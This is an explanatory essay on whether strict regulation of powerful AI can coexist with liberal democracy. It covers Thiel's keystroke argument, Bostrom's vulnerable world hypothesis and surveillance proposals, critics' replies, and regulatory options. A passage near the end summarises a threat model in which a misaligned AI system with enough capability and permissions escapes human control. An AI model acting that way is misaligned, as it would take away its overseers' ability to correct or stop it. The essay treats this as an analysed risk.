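# Liberal democracy and the strict regulation of powerful AI

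## The argument that controlling AI will cost democracy

Strict regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means rules that forbid people to build or use certain AI systems without permission, and enough monitoring to catch those who try anyway. Supporters think the most capable systems will be too dangerous to be available to everyone. Critics, many of them libertarians, argue that effective control would end liberal democracy, because anyone able to stop every dangerous AI system would need the power to watch everyone and overrule any decision. Milder rules, such as a duty to publish safety tests or liability for damage, raise this concern far less.

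The investor Peter Thiel put this argument simply in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, he said, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", which takes something powerful enough to control the whole world. Thiel thinks people who don't want a surveillance state for its own sake will accept one if they are scared enough. In his telling, the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. By July 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Thiel's Antichrist had become a kindly technocrat who cites existential risk to justify sweeping authority, with AI safety researchers as his unwitting infantry. Lichtenberg objects that this portrait exactly fits the people who would regulate Thiel's own investments, and that nobody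 can discuss a rule on its merits once its authors are cast as servants of the Antichrist. Both complaints about Thiel are fair, but they don't address his claim about keystrokes, and people with no interest in the theology make much the same claim.

### The two parts of liberal democracy

Liberal democracy is government by elected and removable rulers who must obey the law, respect individual rights and answer to courts and a free press. The democratic part concerns who rules and how the public can remove them, while the liberal part limits what rulers may do, however many votes they won. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* classifies a country as an electoral democracy if it has free and fair multi-party elections, and as a liberal democracy if it also has individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and a legislature and courts that constrain the executive.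 Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* describes a score based on limits to government, including protection against the tyranny of the majority.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, held that "Who governs me?" is logically a different question from "How far does government interfere with me?" A democracy can take away liberties that its citizens would have kept under some other system, and a liberal-minded despot can leave his subjects largely alone. Berlin granted that self-government may on the whole protect civil liberties better than the alternatives, but he denied that it must. *What, if anything, is wrong with Hayek's model constitution?* reports that the economist Friedrich Hayek told a Chilean newspaper in 1981 that he personally preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism. So a person can fear that AI regulation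 will reduce liberty while caring little about democracy, and an institution that eases fears about liberty may do nothing to ease fears about democracy, or the reverse.

Authoritarian governance is rule by people whom the governed cannot remove and whom courts, legislatures and the press cannot effectively check. Elite governance is a looser term for a small group of officials, experts or company leaders making decisions with little public control, even where elections continue. Libertarianism, by contrast, is a view about the proper size of government. It holds that people have strong rights over themselves and their property, and that the state may use force for little beyond protecting those rights. A libertarian can therefore object to licensing AI at all, even if an elected parliament passed the law, courts review it and voters can repeal it. Such a law does restrict some liberty, but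 it does not by itself undermine liberal democracy, any more than licensing surgeons and airlines does. People arguing about AI often treat a loss of some liberty as if it were a loss of liberal democracy.

An independent central bank is a form of expert rule that a liberal democracy can accommodate. A small committee sets interest rates, voters cannot dismiss its members, and ministers usually cannot give them instructions. This is elite governance, but it covers one narrow task and does not involve monitoring private communications. Inflation figures are public, so legislators can tell when they should take the power back, and they can do so by rewriting the mandate that the legislature gave the bank.

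An elected government that monitors all private messages is not authoritarian by the definition above, because voters can still remove it, but it violates the liberal part of liberal democracy. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the idea that winning an election entitles a leader to conduct mass surveillance, let alone obliges anyone to help. A government that reads everything also knows the opposition's plans and the names of journalists' sources, so elections can continue on schedule while becoming steadily harder for anyone else to win. The labour required used to limit this kind of surveillance. Patel estimates that having AI examine a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold annually. His point holds at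 a slower rate too, provided the price does keep falling.

A company that alone decides who may use a powerful model is harder to classify. Its leaders hold no public office, and courts, newspapers and elections still function. But if much of a country's work depends on the model, this is a private form of elite governance, because the company has power over people's livelihoods through its ability to refuse access, and the public has no vote on its decisions. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argued that those with full access to a model have enormous advantages over those who use it through a restricted service, and that such groups could become more powerful than any state. If that happened, courts and legislatures could no longer check the company, and its rule would be authoritarian whatever its legal form. Patel expects many competing firms, but concedes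 that if only one entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private one.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes free societies as living in a narrow corridor, an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Advanced AI could push a society out of the corridor toward either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that surveils and controls, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its authority to private actors with better machines. The monitoring government is an example of the first danger, and the lone company is an example of the second. Regulation can also put a company in that position. If a licensing office lets only one or two firms hold the best models, the law has made those firms gatekeepers.

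### Why governments consider regulating frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers make one by running a huge amount of computation over text, images and other data, which produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters. The model is general-purpose, so the same system can help a chemistry student and a poisoner. Howard compares it to a computer or a pen, which no manufacturer can guarantee won't be misused. The file is also easy to copy, and once someone steals it or the developer publishes it, nobody can recall it.

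Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers by cause: people who use AI to do harm on purpose, competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. In one of their examples, from 2022, researchers made a simple change to an AI system that designed medicines, so that its scoring rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX, though a list of molecules is still some way from a weapon.

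Patel, who distrusts regulation, explains why AI companies themselves ask for it. Safeguards cost money and time, so a company that adopts them alone falls behind its competitors, and its restraint achieves little unless the whole industry follows. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has written that at the highest levels of risk the right comparison may be nuclear energy or financial regulation rather than ordinary software. Even a writer with strong classical liberal leanings, in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, supports one kind of AI regulation, though only one, which is the state's management of catastrophic risk.

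### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case that control will cost democracy runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems could cause harm so great that even rare failures are intolerable.
2. Preventing this harm needs near-total control over who builds or uses those systems.
3. Such control needs mass monitoring, rule by experts and wide discretion, which liberal democracy cannot grant and still keep in check.
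4. Governments or firms will take these powers rather than accept the danger.

Therefore liberal democracy will give way to authoritarian or elite governance.

Much of the case for premise 1 rests on how many people could hold a dangerous technology. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many actors hold one, a single actor can be enough to cause devastation, even without malicious intent. If just one of many research groups thinks a risky model is safe and publishes it, everyone is exposed to the risk. Suppose each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the yearly risk is about 1 percent with ten holders and about 63 percent with a thousand. The figures are invented and real risks are not independent, but they show why people who start from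 premise 1 soon want to limit the number of holders. The premise is weaker if society can reduce the harm at a later stage. Howard would rather secure the laboratories and DNA printers that an attacker needs, a big job but in his view a much smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

Thiel's remark about keystrokes concerns premise 2. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper on the "vulnerable world" considers whether some inventions could be survivable only under extremely effective global policing. Howard argues similarly, on technical grounds, that only global surveillance of all computers would secure compliance, because models are easy to copy and people can pool ordinary computers over the internet. Howard also calls the attempt to control AI pointless and ineffective, which is a different objection. If control fails whatever anyone does, a country could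 lose its liberties and still suffer the catastrophe.

Of the powers in premise 3, mass monitoring damages the liberal part of liberal democracy and rule by experts damages the democratic part. Discretionary power, an official's freedom to decide cases without a clear rule that fixes the outcome, damages both, because courts have no clear rule to hold the official to and voters cannot easily see what they are judging. Patel worries most about discretion. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a would-be despot could use them against a model that criticises tariffs, or against one whose makers trained it to refuse unlawful orders.

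In a passage from his 1973 essay "Liberalism" (reprinted by Cafe Hayek, 2022), Hayek wrote that when government takes on tasks too extensive and complex for majority decisions to guide, power passes to a bureaucracy "increasingly independent of democratic control". Howard applies this idea to AI when he warns that an undemocratic licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. Hayek was writing about a directed economy, and his claim that this outcome "seems inevitable" is too strong as a general rule. Many democracies have since run large, complicated bureaucracies for decades and still vote their governments out. Whether an AI regulator would remain under democratic control depends largely on how closely it would resemble a central bank, which has one narrow task and results that outsiders can assess.

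Premise 4 is a prediction about behaviour, and governments act on more than fear. They also want growth and military advantage, and may decide to accept the danger. People who fear AI also face influential political opponents. Lichtenberg calls Thiel the most consequential political financier in Silicon Valley's history, and Thiel has spent thirty years arguing against the regulatory state.

The argument is valid only if "control" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. In premise 2 it naturally means a result, that almost nobody builds or uses a catastrophic system without permission, while in premise 3 it means a method, in which officials watch almost everybody and decide for themselves how to respond. A bank gets near-total control of its vault, in the first sense, from a steel door, without following its customers home. If prevention needs only the result, and only the method is fatal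 to liberal democracy, both premises can be true and the conclusion still does not follow.

To close that gap, a defender of the argument has to show that only the method will deliver the result. Thiel skips this step when he goes from dangerous AI to stopping "anyone" from programming it, since premise 1 covers only systems that could do catastrophic harm. Howard does better by quoting Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher who studies ways to build monitoring into chips. In the quotation, Shavit concedes that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing individual citizens' personal computers, which he calls highly unacceptable. Whether enforcement has to be exhaustive depends on the hardware that catastrophic systems need. If they need data centres that only a few companies can afford, inspectors can watch the data centres without monitoring personal computers. If ordinary machines are enough,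 preventing catastrophic systems would require something close to exhaustive enforcement. The answer may also change, since Patel expects that within a year or so almost anyone will be able to train models as good as today's best.

### Whether they can coexist and whether they will

The claim that strict AI regulation will undermine democracy involves two questions. The compatibility question is whether strict regulation and liberal democracy *can* coexist in some arrangement that works and lasts. The likelihood question is whether they *will*, given today's governments and companies.

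Premises 1 to 3 concern compatibility. The relevant evidence is technical (what an inspector can detect, and how much private life the inspection exposes) and institutional (whether courts and legislatures can follow an expert agency's work well enough to correct it). If even one country has kept a dangerous technology under strict control for decades while its elections and courts continued to work well, then the combination is possible for that technology. A failure is much weaker evidence that the two are incompatible, because the country may just have managed things badly.

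Judging likelihood brings in premise 4 and requires evidence about how often governments give back emergency powers, how officials have used the safety and security laws they already have (the US government's treatment of AI companies in 2026 is a recent case), and how sturdy the regulating democracies are. The recent news about their sturdiness is bad. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and the United States was no longer classed as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) attributes the American decline to growing executive power that has severely weakened checks and balances. According to Democracy Without Borders, the same V-Dem report found that 44 countries, with 41 percent of the world's population, were moving toward autocracy, and that Italy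 and the United Kingdom were among the new cases.

All this makes it rash to assume that the officials who inherit an AI regulator will respect the limits its founders wrote down, though it does not count against the possibility of a well-built regulator under democratic control. Patel's case is also mostly about what is likely to happen, rather than what is possible. He accepts that some regulation may be inevitable and could help companies coordinate on safety, but admits that he does not know how to design an AI regulator that would not tempt a power-hungry leader. A workable design would show him that strict regulation can be compatible with liberal democracy, but he would still want to know who would run the regulator before judging whether democracy was likely to survive it.

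## Whether dangerous inventions require universal surveillance

Thiel's complaint about monitoring every keystroke applies to an argument in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom asked what governments would have to do if somebody found an easy way to kill millions of people. In his most extreme answer, the authorities can see everything that anyone types. The paper defends in detail something close to premise 2, the claim that preventing catastrophe needs near-total control. It concerns technology in general, and AI is one of several examples.

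Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, mostly white and none black. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck, because he sees no sign that anyone has been especially careful. He adds that people cannot un-invent things.

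### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people so reliably that illegal acts by individuals or small groups become virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
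- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests pull the other way.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act for money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In 2019, 15 percent was nearly 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government.

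By this definition every liberal democracy is semi-anarchic. A country whose police need a warrant to enter a home cannot make secret crimes virtually impossible, and does not try to. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of black ball

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will cause it. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", a world where anyone can make an atomic bomb from household materials. The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if a year's work by the same five could produce a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

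In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War with a "safe first strike", in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Only the side that attacks first survives more or less intact, so mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. In the real Cold War, by the mid-1960s, both superpowers had weapons that would survive an attack, which made striking first much less attractive.

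Type-2b covers harm that builds up from the small acts of many people. In the "worse global warming" scenario, emissions similar to today's would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, yet each driver or factory owner would still have good private reasons to keep emitting.

A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident caused by a hidden risk, where the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter, and then the planet, into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but calculations can contain mistakes. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most. The bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

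Universal surveillance is central only to controlling Type-1 technologies. A government can usually penalise polluters afterwards, and the few who escape do no great harm. If a state is tempted to strike first, surveillance of its own citizens does little to stop it. Bostrom suspects such surveillance could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have relied on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. More careful experimenters help against a hidden risk, provided that careless ones don't follow. Premise 2, as Thiel understands it, therefore requires a Type-1 technology.

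### Why milder measures fail against easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on that idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to make such a bomb.

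Szilard would try to keep the method secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. In Bostrom's optimistic version, he and Einstein convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and some of the people they dismiss eventually guess the reason. Scientists abroad discover the method independently. After the first few cities are destroyed, the government tries to control the materials. It can't do without metal, so it confiscates glass and batteries, but broken glass lies everywhere and people hide batteries. In the end it pays informers, raids homes and executes people on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

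The story is less far-fetched than it sounds. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Atomic bombs are expensive because their materials are hard to make, which nobody could have known in 1933. Even in the 1940s, experts could be wrong about the bomb. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, declared as an expert in explosives that it would never go off.

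Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological progress would require ending inventive activity nearly everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour selective restraint. For instance, he would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make weapons material easier to produce. More generally, he wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This policy gains time but doesn't solve the problem if defence remains permanently harder than destruction.

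Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual by changing people's motives would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because the number of willing attackers a future technology would require is uncertain by several factors of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 such people exist and that devastation might require anywhere from one to all 10,000 of them, with each factor of ten equally likely. Cutting their number to 5,000 prevents devastation only if it requires more than 5,000 people. That part of the range covers log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30 of the four factors of ten, so the risk falls by about 7.5 percent. Screening works better early on, while only specialists in certain laboratories can use the technology. Persuasion is also more promising for Type-2a, where the attitudes of a few governments may decide the outcome.

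Restricting materials is a good policy for uranium but useless for glass. Threats of punishment don't deter people who don't mind being caught. Bostrom concludes that the remaining option for a technology like easy nukes is to intercept attackers before they act.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what interception might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Wearers may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts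 and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names on purpose.

He writes that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.08 trillion a year. World GDP that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates and roughly $135 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. The total is about 1.2 percent of the first figure and 0.8 percent of the second, so the claim holds only at purchasing-power parity. At market exchange rates, the annual cost per person would have to be below about $114. Neither measure is obviously the right one, because cameras and chips sell at world prices while officers earn local wages.

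The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, since $140 was a supposition, not an estimate. Patel's estimate for America's surveillance cameras works out at $300 per camera a year for only one frame every ten seconds. Continuous video would cost far more today, but if prices fall anywhere near as fast as Patel expects, cost will not protect privacy for long. Cost would be a more lasting obstacle in poor countries. Where output per head is $700 a year, a $140 tag takes a fifth of it, so richer countries would have to pay for the tags and would presumably want a say in how the system worked.

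Mistakes would be a bigger problem than cost. If the AI wrongly flagged each wearer just once a year, officers would have to review about 21 million false alarms a day. Bostrom finds it plausible that the undeterrable residual includes more than one person in a million, which in 2019 meant at least 7,700 people. He expects that if easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter, which would mean 770,000 innocent prisoners if there were 7,700 plotters.

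An elected government could run this system and still face the voters, but the tags would also monitor opposition politicians and journalists. Bostrom suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. In one variant, a random panel of 100 citizens watches an anonymous clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. He sees no fundamental barrier to a system that resists abuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

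A surveillance system takes years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. Bostrom therefore considers building a system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it fully on. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a panic. That's possible, but it assumes that careful people would still control the system when a panic came.

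### The case for global governance

Surveillance in one country is not enough if a germ released anywhere can kill billions everywhere. Bostrom writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent misuse. A state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates, however admirable its institutions were otherwise. This may be the hardest part of the argument for a liberal democrat to accept, because voters could no longer decide for themselves whether their country should have surveillance.

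The case for global governance is broader than the case for surveillance, because it also covers dangers that states create. In the "safe first strike" scenario, every state would be better off if none attacked, but no state can trust the others. A global authority could order them all to dismantle their weapons and could send inspectors to check. Without such an authority, the Cold War powers disarmed only in part after decades of effort, even though all sides accepted that the danger was real, and they spent well over $10 trillion on their nuclear arsenals. Bostrom fears that a new danger might allow much less time for negotiation. He does mention a success without a world government, the Montreal Protocol, through which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those states had substitutes and little to gain from cheating.

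Bostrom wants global governance with a modest scope. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and reckless races to develop dangerous technology, but could leave most other matters to states. His proposal is also alarming, because the hypothesis gives no reason to insist that the authority be legitimate. He notes that one superpower could, in theory, prevent devastation by becoming dominant and imposing its own scheme on everyone in an emergency.

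He concludes that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not recommend either measure outright or decide whether other considerations outweigh that reason. He admits to saying "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, because he thinks people already know them well, but he lists a few serious ones. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a "single point of failure", since a pernicious ideology or special interest that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

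### Protective inventions

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, objects that the urn also contains antidotes. Cheap vaccines, good protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system could each defeat an engineered plague without surveillance. If every black ball has an antidote, Tabarrok argues, faster progress shortens the time the world is exposed. When many people are inventing at once, the antidote is also more likely to arrive no later than the danger.

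In a simple version of the urn, drawing more balls at once slightly improves the chance of being safe. The urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote to it. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes before the black ball half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that both come up in the same handful is 9/99, and the chance of being safe rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 9/99, or about 55 percent.

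One reader of Tabarrok's essay replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. A weapon may need to work only once, in one place, while protection may have to work everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok answered that an antidote should by definition be cheap enough to do the job, such as a vaccine at $1 a dose against a virus that costs $5 per infection. Vaccinating everyone at that price would cost about $8 billion, a trivial sum compared with the harm. But factories and clinics need months to deliver billions of doses, and doubling the speed of research would not make them twice as fast.

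Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's Type-1 category already assumes that defences fail, since otherwise the technology would not devastate civilisation by default. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is then necessary only because the definition makes it so. Both are right, which leaves the factual question of whether there will be a technology that is easy to use, hugely destructive and hard to defend against for long enough to matter. The tags are needed only if there will be, in which case Tabarrok's antidotes would come too late.

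### Whether a world state would be safer

Tabarrok also argues that a global surveillance state would raise the total risk of catastrophe, which makes it a bad choice even for someone who cares only about that risk. To keep its power, it would have to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might strengthen rivals, and keep nuclear weapons and advanced AI for itself. In many of the deadliest events in history, states killed or starved people within their own borders. A government with the power to solve a problem may also not want to solve it. Tabarrok's example is farm subsidies, which economists have criticised for centuries but almost every country still pays.

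Readers replied that Bostrom analyses these powers more than he recommends them, which is fair to him but doesn't answer the point about incentives. They also replied that surveillance might be temporary and limited to certain activities. That would be a better system, but they didn't explain who would make it end.

Tabarrok has shown that a world state adds a risk, but not that it raises the total risk. Let *p* be the chance of a Type-1 catastrophe without surveillance, *s* the share of that risk that surveillance would remove, and *t* the chance that the surveillance state itself becomes a catastrophe. Roughly, surveillance lowers the total risk only if *p* × *s* is greater than *t*. To take invented numbers, if *p* is 10 percent and *s* is 80 percent, *t* has to be below 8 percent. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of any of the three.

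### Mapping the urn

Bostrom mostly treats discoveries as surprises. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes anticipating them with a map of possible technologies that shows which inventions lead to which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Researchers could then find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares the task to repairing a car, which baffles its owner but not a mechanic who knows roughly how the parts fit together. He answers the objection that the map would be hopelessly complex by saying that experts have often called things impossible shortly before somebody did them, and that the burden of proof is on the sceptics.

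That reply is weak, since many things that experts called impossible never happened. It is also unclear whether a good map would make anyone safer. Nielsen observes that naming a dangerous technology can almost be enough to bring it about, and believes that early warnings about AI inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies. An accurate map of black balls would be very useful to the people it was meant to stop, so it would have to be kept secret, and a small group would again hold knowledge that the public can't check. Partial maps are more practical. Bostrom's advice about laser isotope separation is one example, and it didn't require a theory of all technology.

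Ćirković also warns that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual by radicalising people. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is believable. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the effect may be small, because if halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 percent of the risk, doubling it should add about as much. By the same arithmetic, Ćirković's remedy of reducing the residual through deradicalisation may also have little effect.

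### Missing trends and untestable hypotheses

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper by asking for data. People often say that guns, germs and hacking let smaller and smaller groups do more damage, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. These remarks predate today's AI models, and even when they were new, they counted against a gradual increase in danger more than against a sudden jump. Bostrom's argument requires only one such jump, like the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, which a chart of explosive power drawn in 1940 would not have predicted.

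Hanson's other worry is harder to answer. He thinks that reasoning from extreme and unlikely scenarios may make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For any extreme scenario that calls for more government, someone can offer an equally extreme one that calls for less, and there may be no good way to weigh them. He also faults Bostrom for looking for new benefits of governance without looking for new harms.

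Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously, though he doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way. Inventing a cheap doomsday device would show that such devices are possible, but not that disaster had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and thinks most technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. He then asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it stops catastrophes while protecting liberty at least as well as today. He is encouraged that Apple and Google know far more about most people than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ever did, yet seem to have done much less harm. But those companies have operated largely in liberal democracies, with courts, competitors and a free press,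 so their record is little evidence of what would happen if surveillance wore those institutions down.

### Which kind of danger AI would be

In a note, Bostrom considers a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Bostrom classifies this scenario as Type-2a because the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors. If the developers were not racing and all honestly judged an unsafe system to be safe, the disaster would be Type-0.

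*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a danger that could fit either category. In its "state of vulnerability", an AI system has or could get enough capability, resources and permissions to escape human control. Misalignment (goals that differ from those its makers intended) or a malfunction could then set off the disaster. It speculates that most paths from this state end in loss of control, based on a theoretical mapping of possible futures rather than measured frequencies. Because the scenario needs no malicious user, tagging every citizen would do little to prevent it, and the people to watch would be the developers.

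AI becomes a Type-1 danger if ordinary people can use it to cause mass destruction, so it matters what hardware a dangerous system needs. If it needs thousands of specialised chips, those chips are like the uranium in the real history of the bomb, and the main difficulty is getting states to agree. If it runs on a laptop, the laptop is like the glass and the battery in the thought experiment, which everyone already owns.

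A single system can also move from one category to the other. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a finished copy. A model may therefore start out under one company's control and become available to millions once the company, or a thief, releases it as an open-weight model, with its parameters published for anyone to run or alter. Controls on scarce hardware would then have to work before the release, because the hardware needed to run the model may not be scarce.

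Scarcity may not last. Bostrom expects some black balls to be hard to use at first and to become easier over several years. If Patel is right that almost anyone will soon be able to train a model as good as today's best, that period would be short for AI. How much this matters depends on the harm, because, as Nielsen points out, a technology's destructive power depends on the technologies around it. A model that can break into computers may be most dangerous while defenders lack an equally good one to find and repair the flaws, so a head start of a year or two at the frontier could give them enough time. But a model that can guide an amateur through making a plague stays dangerous until the world has a fast defence against plagues. If such a model could run on ordinary machines before that defence existed, Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would apply to AI almost unchanged.

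## How much monitoring AI regulation would need

Most proposals for regulating AI focus on a small number of companies, and few would have the government watch everyone. They differ in whom they cover, what outsiders see and who makes the final decision. The table lists them roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What outsiders see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety information | Large AI developers | Whatever developers must report about their models and tests | The developer |
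| Licences | Large AI developers | Risk assessments and the models themselves | A regulator, before training or release |
| Registration of chips and data centres | Chip factories, buyers and data-centre operators | Where the chips are and who owns them | A regulator, who can refuse a sale |
| Inspection of use | Data-centre operators and, with some methods, their users | The kind of computing, or its full contents | National or foreign inspectors |
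| Limits on personal devices | Device makers and, in strict versions, owners | How many devices exist and what their chips can do | A legislature or regulator |
| Complete halt | Developers, researchers and owners of small clusters | Any large training run, and perhaps research itself | Governments acting together |

### Rules for companies

Requiring developers to publish safety information leaves the decisions to them. California passed such a law in 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI proposed going slightly further in June 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint* (2026), the company wants a federal body that can evaluate frontier models and recommend changes but cannot approve or block their release. A government with only these powers could embarrass a reckless company but could not stop it from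 releasing a model.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards for the most capable AI models and an authority to enforce them, possibly through licences. It also proposed registration and reporting so that governments would know who was building these models. Howard wrote his essay about "dislightenment" in reply. A regulator like the one the paper proposed would read companies' risk assessments and test their models, and would have little need to know which individuals use them.

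Training frontier AI models is so expensive that licensing it affects very few people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and that another jump of the same size is possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of advanced chips, 5 gigawatts of power (the demand of a city of a million people) and hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or start-up can raise that much. But the cost of reproducing any given ability falls over time, so a licence requirement that applies only to the largest training runs will miss cheaper copies of today's best models, while one that applies to every model with a dangerous ability will gradually reach small companies and then universities.

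Licensing works only if the regulator can find unlicensed training, so many proposals start with hardware. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes two approaches: governments can control where AI chips go, or have manufacturers modify the chips. The first approach mostly involves company records and shows a regulator where the chips are, but not how they are being used.

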